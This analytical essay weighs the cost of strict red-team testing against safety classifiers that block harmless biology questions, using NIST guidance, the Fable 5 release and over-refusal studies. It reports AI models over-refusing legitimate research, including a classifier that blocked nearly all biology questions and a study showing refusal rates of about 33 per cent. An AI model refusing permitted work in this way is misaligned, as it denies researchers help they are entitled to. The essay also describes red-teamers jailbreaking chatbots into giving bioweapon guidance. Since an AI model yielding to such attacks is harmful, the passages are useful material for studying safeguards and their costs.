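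The NIST draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse separates states from other actors and gives three example profiles of non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with limited expertise. NIST lists the ability to get round safeguards separately from scientific expertise, so a developer following the draft could model an attacker who is a novice in biology but an expert at jailbreaking, which a realistic test may require. NIST suggests that government agencies supply threat profiles, since they have information about dangerous people that companies lack. It concedes that developers may be unable to imitate a real attacker's time, resources or specialist knowledge accurately.

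NIST does not say which of the three profiles a safeguard has to withstand, or for how long. It advises developers to consider a margin of safety, and a larger one where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. If they still can't manage the risk adequately, NIST advises them to decide whether to change or delay the release. A company that gave its red team 10 hours and another that allowed 1,000 could both say they had followed the draft. Their records would differ, though, because NIST suggests recording the time, access and expertise available to each red team. The EU's Code similarly has companies tell the AI Office what access and resources their evaluators had, so the office could at least ask why a company considered 10 hours enough.

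## What stricter testing and stricter defences cost

A company that gives its red team 10 hours instead of 1,000 saves on testers' fees and can release its model sooner. It may also pass with a weaker defence, since a short test is easier to pass. Debates about strict testing often lump these savings together, although the developer pays for the test, while much of the burden of a stricter defence falls on the biologists, doctors and students whose harmless questions it blocks.

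Strict testing doesn't itself block users' questions. A developer could spend a thousand hours attacking its safeguards, publish the results and still release the model with lenient filters. People who fear that strict testing will hold back medicine are objecting to the pass mark, and they could support a demanding test while arguing for a more forgiving response to its results.

### Expert time

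Anthropic's own teams, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Stronger claims take more hours of testing to support. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, the rule of three applies to hours as it did to attacks. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a jailbreak takes at least 70 hours to find on average, a developer needs about 210 hours of failed attacks. A claim of 1,000 hours needs about 3,000. At an invented fee of $200 an hour, the shorter test costs $42,000 and the longer one $600,000. The longer test would take 20 full-time testers almost four weeks. A leading AI company can easily afford the fees, so the delay probably matters more to it. Testers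 learn as they go, so the steady rate is only a rough assumption.

More money doesn't quickly produce more biological red-teamers. They have to get an answer out of the model and then recognise whether it is dangerous, which few people are trained to do. Companies can pair a jailbreak specialist with a biologist, but biologists' time is still scarce, and software is a poor substitute. FAR.AI's automated graders missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. Kevin Esvelt, a geneticist at MIT who has tested AI systems for years, thinks companies depend heavily on experts. "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix," he said, according to Ynetnews.

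### When a test succeeds

In the summer of 2025 an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that one evening the chatbot told him how to plan a massacre. The chatbot also gave him steps he had not asked about, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Relman won't name the pathogen or the company. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* explains that he fears someone might try the plan.

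Every success of this kind leaves a record that a misuser would want. Scientists shared transcripts of such conversations with the New York Times, so people other than the testers and the companies already have some of these records. More thorough testing produces more records and more working jailbreaks. Developers can limit who sees the material and how long they keep it, but those limits also make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

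Anthropic and OpenAI dispute how dangerous the answers are. Alex Sanderford, who heads trust and safety policy at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between plausible text and what someone would need to act. If he is right, the transcripts are less hazardous to store, but the failures testers find are also less alarming. A developer that treats the answers as harmless when a model produces them can't consistently say they are too dangerous for outside experts to examine.

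Relman thought the safeguards the company added after his tests were insufficient. If he was right, the company took on most of the cost and risk of testing for little benefit.

Outside assessment also remains patchy. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of the model for several other risks but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological ones. The review covers the model's capabilities, not how well its safeguards work, but assessing either requires the same scarce experts. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological classifiers switched off suggest that the obstacles to outside assessment are manageable.

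### The safety margin

Stricter defences can block harmless requests, and this is easiest to see in a classifier. Put simply, the classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a threshold. A developer that wanted to stop only harmful requests would set the threshold where harmful requests begin. Anthropic sets it lower, so the classifier also blocks requests that resemble harmful ones but are very likely harmless. The company calls this range of requests the safety margin.

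The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes, because a harmful request that scores a little too low is still blocked. It also makes jailbreaks harder, because an attacker has to make a harmful request look much more innocent to get it through. Anthropic says that many jailbreaks get only as far as the margin, so the attacker gets past the classifier but obtains only material the company wasn't very concerned about releasing.

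The drawbacks of stricter defences depend on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 100 in every million biology requests are harmful, and a developer is choosing between two settings. All figures are invented.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 1% | 20% |
| Number of harmless requests blocked | About 10,000 | About 200,000 |

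The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests and about 190,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 21,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. This problem remains even with a very accurate classifier, because almost everyone who asks about biology has a good reason.

Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks, and says this requirement carried "real costs" in its dealings with customers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists data retention among the complaints that the next version began to address.

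### Fable 5 and biology

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it set the classifiers' threshold so low that they blocked almost all biology questions, even though it was promoting the model as a tool for drug discovery. The health-industry outlet HLTH (2026) reported that blocked questions went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, while selected biology researchers could use Mythos 5. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting.

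Anthropic expected this frustration and says it accepted it because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The wide margin let people in other fields use the model at once, but in effect it shifted the burden of caution onto biologists.

Over the following weeks the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what it should block and allow. The company described harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. On 7 August it announced that the change had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its own tests. The reduction was mainly in everyday health questions, such as interpreting laboratory results, and in education and clinical work.

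The 85 per cent figure counts all fallbacks, so we can't tell from it how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no comparison of how long attackers needed to beat the old and new versions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the narrower margin weakened security. Any loss may be very small if the old classifier was blocking questions about blood tests whose answers no attacker could have used.

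Fable 5 remained blocked from answering requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Opus 5 now answered instead. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Its announcement gives an example of why dangerous and useful research are hard to separate in these fields. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research into toxic components of snake venom, which a rule against work on toxins would have blocked.

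Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals trusted access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. In early September, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, a consultancy's guide, described the program as invitation-only. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers a later model, says that life scientists can apply. Verification lets a developer keep a wide margin for the public without imposing it on every researcher. This approach probably works best for people at established institutions. When Anthropic vetted users for classifier exemptions in 2025, it considered their organisation's legitimacy and information security, which a student or a two-person start-up may find hard to demonstrate.

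### The CDC and hantavirus

A more serious complaint is that Claude obstructed researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. The claim comes from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, and accounts of that investigation differ in strength. Constantin writes that Claude "blocked" the researchers, while Digital Trends writes that its restrictions "reportedly interfered" with their attempts to work with information about a pathogen. Digital Trends doesn't name the model, say how many requests failed, or report any effect on the outbreak.

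The researchers were probably using a Claude model other than Fable 5. The first death was in April, on a cruise ship, according to a New York Times article in the Miami Herald. The medical publication AJMC cites a Wall Street Journal report of 24 June that the CDC was about to end its response. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about three days of that period. The incident is poor evidence about Fable 5's unusually wide margin, but it still illustrates the harm a false positive can do. A public health agency is an obvious candidate for an exemption, and it needs one before an outbreak starts.

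### How often older models refused

Older Claude models refused many legitimate biology questions in at least one study. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) used questions from a collection designed to study excessive refusal. Anthropic's systems refused 33.1 per cent of them when running Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0 per cent when running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none.

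A hospital that builds its own tool on such a model can't undo these refusals. Let P be the share of legitimate questions that the AI company refuses, and D the share of the remainder that the hospital's own filter blocks. The total share blocked is

B = P + (1 − P) × D

B can never be smaller than P. If the company refuses 33.1 per cent of legitimate questions and the hospital's filter blocks 5 per cent of the rest, about 36 per cent go unanswered.

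A safeguard can distinguish well between dual-use and harmless questions and still block many people it shouldn't. Another of Mahato's experiments matched the two kinds of question by topic. With a Claude Opus model, Anthropic's systems refused the dual-use questions 55.3 percentage points more often. But when Mahato tried two filters with that model on 104 new pairs of questions, neither combination could keep the share of harmless questions blocked within his 20 per cent limit.

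These rates probably overstate how often an ordinary user would be refused, because the questions came from specialised collections. In SecureBio's BioTIER test, almost every model answered nearly all the harmless questions. A zero refusal rate in Mahato's study does not prove that the Google and OpenAI models were safer or better designed, since a model with no safeguards would also refuse nothing.

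### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the US government shut down a public model over a single reported jailbreak. The case concerned cyberattacks, not biology, and most of the public details come from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the outcome. It still illustrates what happens when an authority treats any bypass as a failure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
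| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic can't check nationality in real time and disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 identified software flaws for the Amazon researchers and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic described the flaws in the demonstration it first reviewed as minor and already known. It says other models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic believes the bypass reached only the safety margin.

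That comparison is good evidence that these answers gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a more ambitious user might have got more from it. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any of the model's unique cyber capabilities, but outsiders have to rely mainly on the company's statement.

The government has made little of its reasoning public. Its order cited national security, and Anthropic says the order gave no specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In a letter on 26 June, quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that negotiations had brought "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working on standards for security assessments. After lifting the controls, he posted that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve"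 Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Lutnick did not explain in either statement why this jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify the order.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* offers a better argument for intervention than officials did. Anthropic had itself decided that the model was too great a cyber risk to release publicly without safeguards. If attackers could easily remove those safeguards, the public version would carry much the same risk, and a government might well intervene against another technology that dangerous. The argument is sound, but it depends on how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how much that unlocks, and one narrow jailbreak doesn't establish either.

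Anthropic replied that the same standard, applied to every company, would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. UK AISI's record supports this, since it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The objection is much weaker against a rule that considers the attacker's effort and the severity of the result, as Anthropic's own proposed severity scale does.

The episode also led Anthropic to train a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic says the US government's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, users lost the model for 19 days and then got more false positives in return for a fairly small improvement.

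### Weighing the two errors

In biology, releasing a model whose defence fails could contribute to an epidemic. A wrongly blocked question usually does far less harm. The user can often ask a weaker model, appeal or wait, and the developer can correct the filter later, as Anthropic did in August. This difference in harm is the best argument for accepting a wide margin, especially while a model is new and nobody knows how attackers will approach it. Anthropic's September cases strengthen the argument because they involved skilled users, some of whom hid the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

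The best argument against stricter safeguards is that withholding research can also lead to deaths, even though nobody will ever identify the people who died. According to Axios, Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. Some scientists warn that tighter restrictions could slow medical breakthroughs. A treatment that arrives a year late can't help patients who died in the meantime, so the harm from overly strict restrictions isn't fully reversible either. Strict filters may also push researchers towards models with weaker safeguards, where nobody is watching for misuse.

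OpenAI has leaned towards this second view, if the Wall Street Journal's account is right. The Decoder notes that its executives reportedly told staff the models shouldn't say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. In the same period, some ChatGPT users received the step-by-step guidance on weapons and poisons described earlier. The reports don't establish that the leniency caused those answers, but they show why a company can't judge its filters only by complaints from customers whose questions were blocked, since misusers who get answers won't complain.

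In the invented figures for the margin, 21,000 users are wrongly blocked for every additional harmful request stopped. If each loses five minutes, the total is 1,750 hours, or about one person's working year. If each loses an eight-hour day, it is about 96 working years. If one harmful answer in a million leads to an attack that kills 100,000 people, stopping one harmful request prevents 0.1 deaths on average. Most people would give up a working year for that, but many would hesitate to give up 96, particularly if some of those years would have gone into medical research.

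On these figures, a developer should relax the filter for professionals first, since they lose the most. Anthropic's August update instead unblocked everyday questions and left professional research blocked. This is still defensible, because the ratio of 21,000 to one is an average over all biology. Harmful requests are probably much more common in questions about virology than in questions about blood tests, so blocking virology questions prevents more harm for each virologist wrongly blocked. A single threshold for all of biology would not account for this difference.

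Esvelt would restrict a broader range of biological information and give it only to approved users. A wide margin would then hinder those users less, but the speed and fairness of vetting would matter much more. A researcher who waits six months for access loses six months of work with the model, even if the developer eventually counts the application as a success.

### Using attacks to narrow the margin

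Strict testing conflicts less with usefulness than this trade-off suggests. A developer often chooses a wide margin because it doesn't know how well an attacker can disguise a harmful request, and adaptive testers can find out. Suppose a developer blocks all questions about interpreting blood tests, in case someone uses them to disguise questions about a pathogen. It can unblock them in a trial version and ask skilled testers to exploit the change. If the testers fail after several hundred hours, the developer has good reason to leave those questions unblocked. If they succeed, it can see which part of the margin it needs to keep.

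A test with fixed attacks is less useful for this, because its attacks can't adapt to exploit the newly opened area. But a fixed set of harmless questions can cheaply show whether each version blocks fewer legitimate requests. SecureBio found that Google's added filter increased refusals of dangerous requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro without losing any harmless answers. A better classifier can therefore stop more dangerous requests and block fewer legitimate ones at the same time.

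Anthropic has moved its margin in both directions in response to new information. In June a reported jailbreak led it to widen its cyber filter within weeks, and in August it narrowed its biology filter after a slower review of which requests were harmless. The company credits expert comments and retraining for the August improvement, and doesn't say that it used adaptive attacks to decide where to narrow the filter. Testing could plausibly be used that way, but there is little public evidence of how much it would save. Each change also creates a slightly different defence, so a developer that narrows its margin has to repeat at least some of the testing.
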